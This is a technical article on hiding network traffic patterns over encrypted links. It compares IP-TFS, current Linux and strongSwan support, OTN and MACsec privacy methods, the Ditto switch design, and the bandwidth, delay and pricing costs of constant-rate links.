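Packing means that losing one outer packet can destroy several inner packets. If outer packet 2 goes missing, the receiver has only the first 650 bytes of the second inner packet, nothing of the next two, and not the start of the large one, so four of the five inner packets are lost. The offsets limit the damage. The receiver reads 2,000 in outer packet 3 and 600 in outer packet 4, which show it exactly where to resume. Hopps also allows a sender with spare capacity to pad out an outer packet early, so that the next inner packet isn't split, but leaves open when this is worth the extra delay and complexity.

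The pieces of one inner packet must travel in consecutive outer packets, except that the sender may insert packets made entirely of padding between them. This lets a busy gateway keep to its schedule. If the next real packet isn't ready when it is due, the gateway sends a padding packet on time and the real one after it.

Packets can arrive out of order, so the receiver holds early arrivals until the missing ones arrive or it gives up on them. The suggested default is a window of three packets. Even this can cause a noticeable delay on a slow tunnel, and Hopps also recommends a timer so that the receiver can declare a packet lost without waiting for later ones.

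The outer header can also leak information, because it isn't encrypted. Ordinary IPsec tunnels can copy certain marks from the inner header to the outer one, such as the priority class that determines which packets routers forward first. When an outer packet carries several inner packets, there is often no single mark to copy, and by default an IP-TFS gateway doesn't copy the priority class at all. An administrator can override this default, but doing so reveals some of what the tunnel is supposed to hide.

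### What packing saves

Hopps compares the two methods for a common cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The outer IP header takes 20 bytes and ESP another 34. IP-TFS adds its own four, for a total of 58, which leaves 1,442 bytes for data when the path carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes. The overhead is therefore

58 ÷ 1,442 = 4.02 per cent,

whatever the size of the inner packets, because they all share the same outer packets byte by byte. Some networks carry packets of up to 9,000 bytes, and there the overhead falls to 58 ÷ 8,942, or 0.65 per cent.

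With the older method, usable bandwidth depends on how well the inner packet fits. The table gives some of Hopps's figures for a 1,500-byte limit. Usable bandwidth is the share of a 10-gigabit Ethernet line that inner packets can occupy. The last column shows ordinary ESP without size hiding.

| Inner packet (bytes) | Overhead, old padding | Overhead, IP-TFS | Usable bandwidth, old padding | Usable bandwidth, IP-TFS | Usable bandwidth, ordinary ESP |
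|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,515% | 4.02% | 2.60% | 93.76% | 35.09% |
| 256 | 464.8% | 4.02% | 16.64% | 93.76% | 77.58% |
| 576 | 151.0% | 4.02% | 37.45% | 93.76% | 88.62% |
| 1,442 | 0.3% | 4.02% | 93.76% | 93.76% | 95.12% |
| 1,500 | 100.0% | 4.02% | 48.76% | 93.76% | 95.30% |

The overhead columns are not quite comparable. For inner packets that fit into one outer packet, the old-padding figures omit the 54 bytes of headers, while the IP-TFS figures include headers. With headers included, the old-padding overhead is 3,650 per cent for a 40-byte packet and, for a 1,442-byte packet, the same 4.02 per cent as under IP-TFS. The bandwidth columns include everything, so they are better for comparison.

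Those columns can be checked by arithmetic. A 1,500-byte packet occupies 1,538 bytes on an Ethernet line, including the frame header, checksum and required gap between frames. IP-TFS fills 1,442 of those bytes with data, or 93.76 per cent. With old padding, a 40-byte inner packet fills only 40 of them, or 2.6 per cent. The line therefore carries about 0.8 million 40-byte packets per second with old padding and 29.3 million with IP-TFS.

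Without encryption, the same line would carry only 14.9 million. IP-TFS carries more small packets than plain Ethernet because Ethernet adds 38 bytes to every frame and pads very short payloads to 46 bytes, whereas IP-TFS puts about 36 small packets in each outer packet and adds the framing only once for all of them.

Old padding works well only for packets that nearly fill the frame. It is as good as IP-TFS for 1,442-byte packets, and a 1,446-byte packet would still fit. But most computers send full-size packets of 1,500 bytes during a file transfer, and these are too long once the gateway adds its headers. The gateway has to split each one and pad the remainder up to a second full packet, so usable bandwidth drops to about half. An operator can avoid this by setting the computers to send slightly shorter packets.

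That handles the data but not the replies. A computer receiving a file over TCP typically sends one small acknowledgement for every two packets. If the gateway pads each acknowledgement to full size, a transfer that fills the line in one direction also fills about half of it in the other. This may be acceptable if the return direction is otherwise idle, but two sites that exchange large files both ways would notice the lost capacity.

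Larger frames make IP-TFS more efficient and the older padding method less efficient. On a path that carries 9,000-byte packets, IP-TFS can use 98.94 per cent of the line. The older method can use only 16.6 per cent when the inner packets are 1,500 bytes, because each one needs about 7,500 bytes of padding.

All these figures assume that data is always waiting to be sent, so they exclude the padding sent when the queue is empty. IP-TFS sends as much of that padding as the older method would.

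Packing adds very little delay on a 10-gigabit line. A 40-byte packet has to wait while the gateway sends the rest of the outer packet around it. That takes 1.17 microseconds for a 1,500-byte outer packet, against 1.12 with old padding, and 7.17 microseconds for a 9,000-byte one, against 7.12. Light travels about 240 metres of fibre in 1.17 microseconds and about 1.5 kilometres in 7.17. These figures leave out the wait for the next tick and any time in the queue, which can be far longer on a tunnel set to a lower rate.

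### When a tunnel may ignore congestion

Computers on a shared network normally send more slowly when packets are lost, because loss usually means that a router is receiving more traffic than it can forward. A constant-rate tunnel keeps sending at the same rate. If a link carrying a tunnel of 300 megabits per second becomes overloaded, other users' file transfers slow down while the tunnel continues to send 300 megabits per second, much of which may be padding.

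Hopps therefore defines two modes. In the non-congestion-controlled mode, the tunnel sends at a constant rate even when the network is congested. An operator may use this mode only with full administrative control over every path the tunnel might take, so as to guarantee the bandwidth and avoid harming other traffic. This allows it on an organisation's own fibre but not on the public internet. It is less clear whether a carrier's service with guaranteed bandwidth qualifies, because it meets the purpose of the rule but the carrier runs the equipment.

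With guaranteed bandwidth, packet loss is a sign that something is wrong, so the gateway should report it to the administrator. Hopps also recommends a "circuit breaker" that shuts the tunnel down if losses stay above a set level for a set time. The constant-rate mode is also acceptable where the gateways run ESP inside a TCP connection, because TCP handles the congestion. The standard treats this as a last resort.

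In the congestion-controlled mode, outer packets keep their fixed size but the gateway sends fewer of them when the network is congested. The standard leaves the choice of algorithm open and offers one as an example, designed to take about as much bandwidth as an ordinary TCP connection would under the same conditions. Its main formula is

X = 1 ÷ [R × (√(2p/3) + 12 × √(3p/8) × p × (1 + 32p²))],

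where X is the rate in packets per second, R is the round-trip time in seconds and p is the rate of loss events (several losses within one round trip count once).

Suppose the round trip takes 50 milliseconds and one packet in a thousand triggers a loss event. The formula gives about 770 packets per second, or 9 megabits per second with 1,500-byte packets. To sustain the 300 megabits per second of the earlier example, the tunnel could have no more than about one loss event per million packets, or about one every 40 seconds. A long tunnel across a busy network may therefore send at a much lower rate than the operator requested.

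The gateways need to measure R and p, so the header grows from four bytes to 24 to hold timestamps and the loss rate. They must exchange these values at least once per round trip. If the sender hears nothing for several round trips, it treats the silence as congestion. In the example algorithm, it halves its rate after four round trips of silence.

An eavesdropper can see the sending rate rise and fall. Hopps argues that this reveals nothing as long as network congestion causes the changes and the traffic inside the tunnel doesn't affect that congestion. Under the standard, operators should use the constant-rate mode if the tunnel's traffic affects congestion predictably. A later section explains how Hopps's conditions can fail.

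The standard also permits a sender to vary its rate for other reasons, such as the amount of data in the queue, but treats the confidentiality of such a tunnel as out of scope. The most widely available implementation varies its rate in this way.

### What current software sends

On a Linux gateway, a program such as strongSwan or Libreswan negotiates keys and settings with the other end of the tunnel. The kernel encrypts and sends the packets, so whether the tunnel runs at a constant rate depends on the kernel.

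All three gained support for RFC 9347 in 2025. Going by their documentation and source code up to September 2026, none of them uses it to send at a constant rate.

| Software | First version with AGGFRAG | Packs and splits packets | Pads outer packets in this mode | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 6.14 (March 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| strongSwan | 6.0.2 (July 2025) | Yes, through the kernel | No | No |
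| Libreswan on Linux | 5.2 (February 2025) | Yes, through the kernel | No | No |

The help text for the Linux kernel's AGGFRAG build option describes the feature as "demand driven (i.e., non-constant send rate)" and notes that the developers have left out congestion control for that reason. When Hopps, who also wrote the kernel code, submitted it to the Linux kernel developers, his cover letter gave two sound reasons to use it, neither related to eavesdroppers: more bandwidth for small packets and fewer problems with packets too large for the path.

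When a packet arrives for the tunnel, the kernel queues it and starts a timer, unless the timer is already running (Hopps, 2022, *xfrm_iptfs.c*). When the timer expires, the kernel packs the queued packets and sends them all at once. The timer doesn't start again until another packet arrives. If nothing arrives, the gateway sends nothing, so an eavesdropper can see every idle period.

The timer's default delay is zero, so packets that arrive a millisecond apart leave about a millisecond apart. A longer delay lets more packets collect and blurs their timing slightly, but the gateway's output still follows its input.

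Linux also packs packets differently from the standard's example. The kernel adds another inner packet to an outer one only if the whole packet fits, and splits only inner packets too large for an outer packet of their own. If the five packets from Hopps's example were in the queue together, and each outer packet had the same 1,400 bytes of room, Linux would send five outer packets containing 750, 1,050, 1,400, 1,400 and 200 bytes, whereas a constant-rate gateway would send four of equal size on its usual schedule. An eavesdropper on the Linux tunnel would see a burst of packets and could easily work out the total of 4,800 bytes from their sizes.

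Aggregation does hide some detail. In that burst, the second outer packet contains three inner packets, and an observer can't see where one ends and the next begins. But this is a by-product of efficient packing, and it disappears when traffic is light and each outer packet carries only one inner packet.

strongSwan (2025) was careful to distinguish the two features when it announced version 6.0.2. The release supports "basic" AGGFRAG, and the announcement adds that IP-TFS is not yet available. The project's manual page, strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, still carried the same warning in September 2026, and noted that the kernel doesn't pad smaller packets up to the configured size.

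Because the setting is written `mode = iptfs`, an administrator could reasonably but wrongly expect it to provide IP-TFS. If the other gateway doesn't support the mode, the connection silently becomes an ordinary tunnel, because strongSwan doesn't yet enforce the choice. The setting also can't be combined with the older TFC padding, so someone who already pads every packet to 1,400 bytes and switches to `iptfs` for better protection would expose packet sizes that the old configuration concealed.

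strongSwan's own test shows what the mode is good at. One computer sends another four pings in quick succession, and the gateway, which the testers have told to wait a little for more packets, puts all four into a single ESP packet. The replies come back so close together that the other gateway combines them too, without any added delay. An eavesdropper sees one packet each way instead of four, but the length of that packet still depends on how many pings it contains.

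The Libreswan Project (2025) lists RFC 9347 among the new features of version 5.2. On Linux, Libreswan hands its packets to the same kernel code, so it can't send at a constant rate there either.

The 2005 method for hiding only packet sizes is still available. The Libreswan manual describes an option, `tfc`, that pads outgoing tunnel packets to a chosen size, up to the largest the path allows. It is off by default, works only on Linux and turns itself off if the other gateway reports that it can't handle the padding. Because the option affects only outgoing packets, it has to be set on both gateways to pad traffic in both directions. Padding doesn't hide the number or timing of the packets.

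A Linux gateway can thus send either padded packets or efficiently packed ones of varying sizes, in both cases on an irregular schedule. Neither option comes close to meeting the independence criterion. The missing part is fairly small, though. The standard leaves all the IP-TFS settings to the sender and requires receivers to accept whatever packet size and rate the sender chooses, so a future kernel could add a steady timer and some padding without changing the wire format.

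Commercial gateways may already send at a constant rate, but a data sheet that mentions RFC 9347 doesn't prove it, since Linux supports the same RFC without doing so. A buyer can check by recording the encrypted side of an idle tunnel for a few minutes. A gateway in constant-rate mode will keep sending packets of equal size at equal intervals, while the Linux code will send almost nothing.

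## How is it done on Ethernet and optical links at 100 gigabits per second?

At 100 gigabits per second, the easiest way to get a constant-rate encrypted link is to encrypt one that already runs at a constant rate. Long-distance fibre equipment sends bits continuously and fills gaps in the customer's data with an idle signal. Encrypting that signal along with the data hides how busy the link is without using extra bandwidth, as military link encryptors did at teleprinter speed. An organisation that encrypts Ethernet frames instead has to produce the constant stream itself.

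### Encrypting optical frames

Carriers commonly run their long-distance fibre on the optical transport network (OTN), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) explains that the equipment loads customers' data into fixed-length frames and sends them with no gaps in between. On a 100-gigabit link, a 16,320-byte frame leaves every 1.17 microseconds.

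| Part of the frame | Bytes | Can an eavesdropper read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead (alignment, labels, fault reports) | 64 | Yes |
| Payload | 15,232 | Not if the equipment encrypts it |
| Error correction | 1,024 | Yes, but it only helps to repair the encrypted frame |

OTN equipment keeps the payload full even when customers send less than it can hold. A 100-gigabit Ethernet port also transmits continuously, sending idle blocks between frames, and OTN equipment can carry that whole signal, idle blocks included. For slower packet traffic, the equipment wraps each packet separately and inserts its own idle frames between them.

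Encryption makes idle blocks look like data, so an eavesdropper can't pick them out. OTN equipment also scrambles its signal, but only to help the receiver recover the timing, and anyone who knows the standard can undo the scrambling. Microsemi's *"In-flight" Encryption in Service Provider Networks* (2016), a chip maker's white paper, describes encrypting the payload and putting the tag that lets the receiver detect tampering into spare overhead bytes, so the frame doesn't grow.

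An eavesdropper can use the 64 readable bytes to learn the identifiers of the link's endpoints, the type of signal in the payload, how the carrier has divided the payload among customers, and whether anything has failed. None of this should depend on how much data a customer is sending. The overhead also records the number of customer bytes in each frame. This number varies because the customer's clock and the carrier's never run at exactly the same speed, so the equipment adds a varying amount of filler. For one type of 1-gigabit storage link, the number alternates between 13,062 and 13,063. Those bytes include the storage link's own idle signal, so the number doesn't change with the load.

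Link management can still reveal the traffic pattern. OTN lets a carrier enlarge or shrink a customer's share of a link without interrupting service. If the carrier resized the share to follow demand, an observer could read the demand from the overhead, as from an unencrypted satellite slot plan. Another overhead field indicates that a customer's signal has failed, so an observer could probably also tell if an office switched off its router every night. The carrier therefore has to keep the customer's share fixed, and the customer has to keep its equipment on.

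Above 100 gigabits per second, carriers can use a newer frame called FlexO, which combines several 100-gigabit streams. According to ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements G.709.1* (2024), FlexO's optional encryption, FlexOsec, encrypts the payload but leaves an alignment field and two overhead fields readable. Together, these fields take up 1,280 of the frame's 657,920 bits. The overhead shows how many 100-gigabit streams are in use, but not how much data each one carries.

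FlexOsec protects each stretch of the route separately, between two pieces of the network operator's equipment. The operator holds the keys, and the payload is unencrypted inside that equipment. Customers who don't want to rely on the operator therefore need either their own optical equipment on leased fibre or a method that works on Ethernet frames.

### Why MACsec leaves the gaps visible

A 100-gigabit Ethernet port sends a continuous stream of bits, but MACsec doesn't hide the traffic pattern on it. MACsec first encrypts the contents of each frame. The port then divides the stream into short blocks, marks where each frame starts and ends, and inserts idle blocks between frames. Because the port adds the markers and idle blocks after encryption, it sends them unencrypted.

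An eavesdropper can use the markers to measure each frame, then subtract the 32 bytes that MACsec adds to get its exact original length. The number of idle blocks gives the gap before the next frame.

An encryptor that worked below this step would hide the markers and the idle blocks, as OTN encryption does. Engineers have demonstrated this on 10-gigabit Ethernet. In January 2026, two engineers at China Mobile proposed that the IEEE take up encryption at this level for links between data centres (Cheng and Wang, *Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Inter-Datacenter Interconnection*), but it is not yet part of the Ethernet standard.

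### MAC Privacy protection

The IEEE's existing method, MAC Privacy protection, works above MACsec. The IEEE published it in 2023 as 802.1AEdk, an amendment to the MACsec standard. *MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes the intended users as organisations that face determined, well-funded adversaries, mostly on fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth.

The new step wraps whole Ethernet frames, including their addresses, in a frame addressed to the device at the other end of the link. MACsec then encrypts the contents, so an eavesdropper sees only the addresses of the two devices. The wrapping is useless without MACsec because, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux Kernel Module* points out, anyone who intercepts the unencrypted traffic can see exactly how the sender has altered it.

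Every conforming device must support both privacy frames and privacy channels. A privacy frame wraps a single Ethernet frame and can pad it to a set boundary. This hides the addresses and partly hides the length, but not the timing, because the privacy frame leaves at almost the same moment as the original would have. A privacy channel sends units of a fixed size at regular intervals, and each unit can hold several frames, pieces of frames or only padding. Like an IP-TFS receiver, the receiver accepts any valid arrangement without negotiating it first, so the sender can decide how much efficiency and delay to give up for privacy, according to *802.1AEdk*, IEEE 802.1's official summary.

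While the standard was still a draft, Fedyk (2021), in *MACsec Privacy Frame Stats Review*, worked out how large the units should be. A full-size Ethernet frame has 1,500 bytes of data and 18 of addresses and labels. Wrapping it adds two bytes, and the outer addresses, encryption fields and checksum add another 52, for a total of 1,572. Ethernet also needs 20 bytes' worth of time between frames. A channel that used a whole 100-gigabit line could therefore send a unit every 127 nanoseconds, and

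1,500 ÷ 1,592 = 94 per cent

of the line could carry data. This is about what IP-TFS achieves with 1,500-byte packets.

Small frames use less line time when they share a privacy unit. With plain MACsec, 24 minimum-size frames use 2,784 bytes of line time, while one privacy unit holding all 24 uses 1,592. The saving only appears when enough frames are waiting to fill the unit.

Fedyk also gives an example in which a receiver collects 250 units from a channel, and user data fills about 45 per cent of their space. 107 of the units contain only padding, and they account for 162,640 of the 209,484 padding bytes. Most of the waste therefore comes from a shortage of traffic, not from poor packing.

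### Urgent frames and the schedule

Ethernet equipment can give frames different priorities and send the urgent ones first. MAC Privacy uses the same priorities to decide whether a frame travels in a channel, in a privacy frame of its own or without privacy protection. An urgent frame outside the channel may still be on the line when the channel's next unit is due, which delays that unit. Seaman explains that the sender spaces the units to allow for these delays.

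Suppose a channel takes up 10 of a line's 100 gigabits per second, so that a unit is due every 1.27 microseconds. A full-size urgent frame occupies the line for 0.13 microseconds and can delay the next unit by about a tenth of the interval. Seaman (2020), in *Transmit selection and traffic shaping for Privacy Channels*, sets out when this delay is acceptable. A unit's timing must never depend on its contents, so designers must make sure that packing real frames doesn't take noticeably longer than adding padding. The timing may depend on other frames only if their priority is already visible from outside. In the example, an eavesdropper can infer from the late unit only that an urgent frame went first, which the eavesdropper has already seen.

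Urgent frames are a bigger problem, because if an organisation sends its phone calls outside the channel to avoid delay, an eavesdropper may be able to tell when people are on the phone. The organisation can instead keep urgent frames in the channel and send them ahead of other frames. In Fedyk's draft, the sender can interrupt a long frame, insert an urgent one and then send the rest of the long frame. The urgent frame still has to wait for the next unit, and the receiver can't release it until the whole unit has arrived and passed its integrity check. On the 10-gigabit channel, this adds at most about 1.4 microseconds if no other urgent frames are waiting, a delay that would affect few applications.

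MAC Privacy software is at an early stage. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing a Linux kernel module for it in Rust. The project also includes a test traffic generator and an add-on for the packet inspection program Wireshark, because no open-source samples of MAC Privacy traffic were available. The laboratory has described its plans but reported no speeds, and there seems to be no published test of a privacy channel at 100 gigabits per second.

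### Ditto's repeating pattern

The best-documented system at that speed is Ditto, which Meier and colleagues built from ordinary programmable switches. These switches can handle terabits per second because they do a fixed amount of work on each packet. They can't run loops or split or merge packets, so Ditto can't use the packing that IP-TFS and privacy channels rely on. It can only pad packets, delay them or insert dummy packets.

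Ditto limits the padding by repeating a fixed sequence of different packet sizes. Meier and colleagues give the example of traffic in which a quarter of the packets are 500 bytes long, a quarter are 1,000 and half are 1,500. Ditto puts each packet into the smallest slot that will hold it. The last column of the table follows from their example and assumes that a real packet is waiting for every slot.

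| Repeating pattern (bytes) | Average padding per packet (bytes) | Largest share of the stream that can be real data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 375 | 75% |
| 1,000, 1,500 | 125 | 90% |
| 500, 1,000, 1,500, 1,500 | 0 | 100% |

The longest pattern needs no padding, but it makes packets wait for a slot of the right size. If ten 1,500-byte packets arrive in a row, Ditto sends dummies in the 500- and 1,000-byte slots while most of the ten wait. With the shortest pattern, any packet can take the next slot. Longer patterns also reorder more packets, because a small packet can overtake a large one that arrived earlier.

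To choose the sizes, the operator measures the traffic beforehand and divides it into as many equal groups as the pattern has slots, from the smallest packets to the largest. For a pattern of L slots, numbered from 0, the size of slot i is

Pᵢ = the (i + 1) × 100 ÷ L percentile of the packet sizes.

With four slots, these are the 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, which in the example are 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. A badly chosen pattern wastes capacity but is just as secure.

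Keeping to the pattern is difficult. A switch can take packets from several queues in turn (round-robin scheduling). If Ditto had one queue for each slot, this would produce the right sequence of sizes as long as every queue held a packet. But the scheduler skips empty queues, so an eavesdropper would notice the missing slot and know that no packet of that size had been waiting.

Meier and colleagues solved this by giving each slot two queues. Real packets go into a high-priority queue and dummies into a low-priority one, which the switch keeps topped up by copying dummy packets that circulate inside it. When a slot comes round, the switch sends a real packet if there is one and a dummy if there isn't. For example, an 800-byte packet joins the high-priority queue for the 1,000-byte slot. When its turn comes, the switch adds 200 bytes of padding and sends it on for encryption, for instance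 with MACsec. (Plain MACsec leaves addresses readable, so dummies also have to carry the same addresses as real packets.)

Existing switches can't combine queues this way in a single step, so Ditto sends every packet through the switch twice. On the first pass, each pair of queues releases packets at a fixed share of the total rate. The packets then leave through a port that loops back into the switch, and on the second pass the round-robin scheduler puts them in order.

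Padding also needs a workaround. Programmable switches can add headers to a packet, so Ditto builds its padding from meaningless headers of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bytes. It can add at most 254 bytes per pass. Padding a 500-byte packet to 1,500 bytes therefore takes four passes, which uses up the switch's internal capacity and may delay other packets.

### How well Ditto performed

To test Ditto, Meier and colleagues connected two switches by a protected 100-gigabit link. One server sent traffic into the first switch, a second server collected it at the far end, and two more switches took measurements. The test traffic was a recording of internet backbone traffic from January 2019 and two artificial streams, one that suited Ditto well and one that suited it badly. The researchers raised the amount of real traffic in the output while keeping the total at 100 gigabits per second.

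| Traffic | Packet sizes | Real traffic carried almost without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All 1,480 bytes | Up to 90 gigabits per second |
| Uniform | Spread evenly from 60 to 1,480 bytes | Up to 70 gigabits per second |
| Internet backbone | Mostly under 70 or over 1,400 bytes | Up to 60 gigabits per second |

Real file transfers slow down when packets go missing, but recorded traffic doesn't, so the researchers also ran file transfers, internet calls and web browsing alongside the recorded traffic. These applications performed about as well with Ditto as without it until the load reached 70 to 80 gigabits per second, depending on the traffic. The paper's main figure is 70, which is accurate for the applications but slightly high for the backbone recording, where the switch began to lose packets above 60.

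Above that level, the switch drops packets and file transfers slow down, although the packets that get through arrive with little extra delay. The real traffic pattern stays hidden because Ditto drops real packets rather than change the pattern it transmits. Meier's APNIC article *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022) confirms that overload affects performance but not protection.

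The losses come largely from the switch, not from the repeating pattern itself. The switch's rate limits are accurate only on average, so a short burst can overflow a queue. Packets that need several rounds of padding also compete for the ports that loop them back. Meier and colleagues simulated a switch that could send a dummy packet whenever a queue was empty and add any amount of padding at once. With the backbone traffic, one megabyte of memory was enough to hold the waiting packets at loads up to 90 per cent. At full load, just under 8 per cent of packets arrived out of order. A single pattern also worked about equally well across ten months of recordings, so an operator wouldn't need to change it often.

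According to the researchers, most organisations use much less than 60 per cent of their long-distance links, so 70 gigabits per second would be enough for them. Google and Microsoft run theirs close to full. On those links, Ditto could protect only the more urgent traffic, which makes up less than half of the total.

The evidence that the hardware hides traffic is good but incomplete. The gaps between packets had almost the same distribution at every load from zero to 100 gigabits per second. That rules out the simplest leaks, but the order of the gaps might still depend on the traffic even if their distribution doesn't. The switch also sometimes deviated from the pattern by sending two packets of one size before moving on to the next. The researchers attributed these errors to the scheduler and found that their size didn't depend on the load.

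Meier and colleagues also tried an attack called Deep Fingerprinting, which uses a neural network to recognise websites from encrypted traffic. It successfully identified up to nine websites when Ditto was off, but did no better than guessing when Ditto was on. However, the attack used only the direction of each packet, not its size or timing, and the link ran at 500 megabits per second so that an ordinary program could record the traffic. They argue that a faster link wouldn't have helped the attacker.

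Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) later objected to the amount of hardware Ditto needs. In *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*, which proposes a rival system called Securitas, they count six looped ports and nine queues for just three packet sizes, with two queues for each size on the first pass and one for each on the second. How much the port count matters depends on the setting. Meier and colleagues estimate that a 64-port switch could still protect around 20 links, which is plenty for most sites' gateways.

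Xie and colleagues also calculated that Ditto would add between 149 and 346 per cent to the traffic of someone visiting a single website over a 100-megabit home connection. Ditto is a poor fit for this case because its designers meant it for busy links shared by a whole site, and a constant-rate link has to send a lot of padding when one person is using it to load one page.

### Faster than 100 gigabits

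Optical encryption can be extended to higher speeds fairly easily. FlexO interfaces run at up to 800 gigabits per second, and the equipment encrypts each 100-gigabit stream separately, so a 400-gigabit interface needs four encryptors in parallel. In May 2026 the chip company Altera was offering a 100-gigabit encryption design for both OTN and FlexO (*100 Gbit/s AES-GCM OTNsec FlexOsec Product Brief*). At 800 gigabits per second, as at 100, gaps in the customer's data are filled with idle signal before encryption. ITU-T describes the design but doesn't report tests of how well it hides traffic.

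Methods that pad packets or add dummy packets seem to have no published tests at 400 gigabits per second or above. Ditto was tested at up to 100. An operator could run four Ditto links in parallel, each with its own pattern. This ought to be as secure as a single link, but nobody appears to have published a test of it either.

In a 2024 presentation to IEEE 802.1, *new requirements and challenges of network link security*, China Mobile argued that even plain MACsec is too slow for the links inside AI data centres. It asked for delays of a few nanoseconds and bandwidth efficiency above 95 per cent. It put MACsec's delay at more than 100 nanoseconds at 400 gigabits per second, and its efficiency with the smallest frames at 72.4 per cent. The efficiency figure follows from the frame overhead, since a 64-byte frame uses 84 bytes' worth of line time without MACsec and 116 with it. But large transfers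 mostly use full-size frames, which lose only about 2 per cent to MACsec. The delay also matters much less between distant sites, because light takes 100 nanoseconds to cover about 20 metres of fibre.

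## What does a constant rate cost?

A constant-rate link uses extra bandwidth for cover traffic and can delay real data. Raising the rate shortens the delay but requires more padding.

### Bandwidth

Let C be the link's rate and m the average rate of real traffic. Utilisation is m/C. Everything else the link sends is cover traffic, so for every bit of real data it sends

C/m − 1

bits of cover. If real traffic averages 25 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit link, utilisation is 25 per cent and the link sends three bits of cover for each real one. At 70 per cent utilisation, it sends 0.43.

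Strictly, C is the rate left after packet headers, about 94 per cent of the line rate for 1,500-byte packets. The average also has to include nights and weekends, so an office that uses 80 per cent of its link for 50 hours a week and nothing the rest of the time has a utilisation of 24 per cent.

Each direction needs its own calculation because each has its own schedule. If a site sends 70 gigabits per second and receives 5 over a link that runs at a constant 100 each way, the two directions together carry 1.67 bits of cover per real bit, even though 70% of the outgoing traffic is real.

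### Delay when traffic is smooth

Suppose a link sends one packet, real or dummy, every T seconds. Real packets arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and each fills one slot. A new packet waits T/2 on average for the next slot to begin, plus T for each packet ahead of it in the queue.

Call the average wait W and the utilisation u. Packets arrive at a rate of u/T per second and each waits W seconds, so on average uW/T of them are in the queue. This gives

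W = T/2 + uW, and therefore W = T ÷ [2(1 − u)].

On an ordinary line with random arrivals and a fixed sending time, known in queueing theory as an M/D/1 queue, the average wait is uT ÷ [2(1 − u)]. A constant-rate link of the same speed adds only half a slot to this, because a packet that finds the line idle must wait for the next slot instead of leaving at once.

The table gives the average wait with 1,500-byte packets, in microseconds.

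| Utilisation | Wait in slots | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 1.67 | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 5 | 600 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 50 | 6,000 | 60 | 6 |

For smooth traffic, the wait adds relatively little delay on most long links, because light takes about 5,000 microseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Small packets that share a slot usually wait a little less than the table shows.

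Slow tunnels are the exception, partly because the receiver may hold packets while it waits for missing ones. With the window of three packets that Hopps suggests and no timer for lost packets, this can add 36 milliseconds of delay at 1 megabit per second, which a caller might notice when combined with other delays. At 100 gigabits per second, the added delay is about a third of a microsecond.

### Delay when traffic comes in bursts

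Most real traffic is less smooth than this. A computer sending a large file produces a long burst of packets, which must all cross the link at its fixed rate. At C bits per second, a burst of V bits takes about V/C seconds. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and more than two hours at 1 gigabit per second.

If other traffic keeps arriving at an average rate of m, the queue takes V/(C − m) to clear. With 70 gigabits per second of other traffic on the 100-gigabit link, that is almost four and a half minutes. The gateway can send phone calls ahead of the file, but it can't store a terabyte in its queue, so most of the data has to wait on the sending computer.

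A constant-rate link needs more capacity when bursts have to meet a deadline. Suppose a burst of V bits comes once every P seconds and has to arrive within D seconds. The link needs a rate of at least V/D, but the average load is only V/P. With no other traffic, utilisation is therefore at most D/P, whatever the burst's size. The table applies this to a site that sends one terabyte a day.

| Time allowed | Rate needed | Utilisation | Bits of cover per real bit |
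|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 gigabits per second | 0.07% | 1,439 |
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits per second | 4.2% | 23 |
| 6 hours | 370 megabits per second | 25% | 3 |
| 12 hours | 185 megabits per second | 50% | 1 |
| 24 hours | 93 megabits per second | 100% | 0 |

An operator who needs a high rate for urgent bursts can still reduce the waste by sending less urgent data, such as backups and archive copies, in slots that would otherwise carry dummies. The gateway can hold this data in a low-priority queue until a slot is free, and the stream looks the same to an eavesdropper.

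### Who pays for the cover traffic?

As with the military teleprinter circuits, filling a dedicated link uses capacity that the customer has already paid for. Companies that need a lot of capacity over long distances commonly lease a "wavelength", one colour of light on a carrier's fibre, for a fixed monthly price. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), an annual review by a telecoms research company, puts a 100-gigabit wavelength between Miami and São Paulo at $12,000 a month in late 2024. The main Africa–Europe route cost $32,272, which was 5.9 times the London–New York price. (These prices exclude installation and the local connections at each end.)

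The lease adds to the cost of hiding traffic only if the customer buys a faster link than it would otherwise need. Schult (2026) reports in *400G* that in late 2025 a 400-gigabit wavelength cost 2.6 times as much as a 100-gigabit one between Frankfurt and London, and 3.9 times as much between Los Angeles and Tokyo. On either route, upgrading cuts the time to send a burst to a quarter, so the upgrade is better value between Frankfurt and London. Schult adds that all but the very largest users still normally lease wavelengths, while the largest can save by owning fibre.

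Cloud companies sell dedicated links too, but often charge for data as well. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a 10-gigabit link from a customer's office for a flat $12.33 an hour, or about $9,000 a month. In AWS's pricing example, the office transfers five terabytes in a month, less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 3,285 terabytes the link could carry in each direction. The customer could fill the rest with dummy traffic without paying any more.

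On another service, Direct Connect, a charge per gigabyte can far exceed the price of the connection itself. AWS lists a 10-gigabit connection outside Japan at $2.48 an hour, or about $1,800 a month. Transfer into its cloud is free, but AWS charges for data going out, at a rate that depends on the location. If the customer filled the outgoing direction all month, every cent per gigabyte would add about $33,000 to the bill. AWS can't distinguish dummies from real data if the customer's gateway has encrypted both, so it would charge for both.

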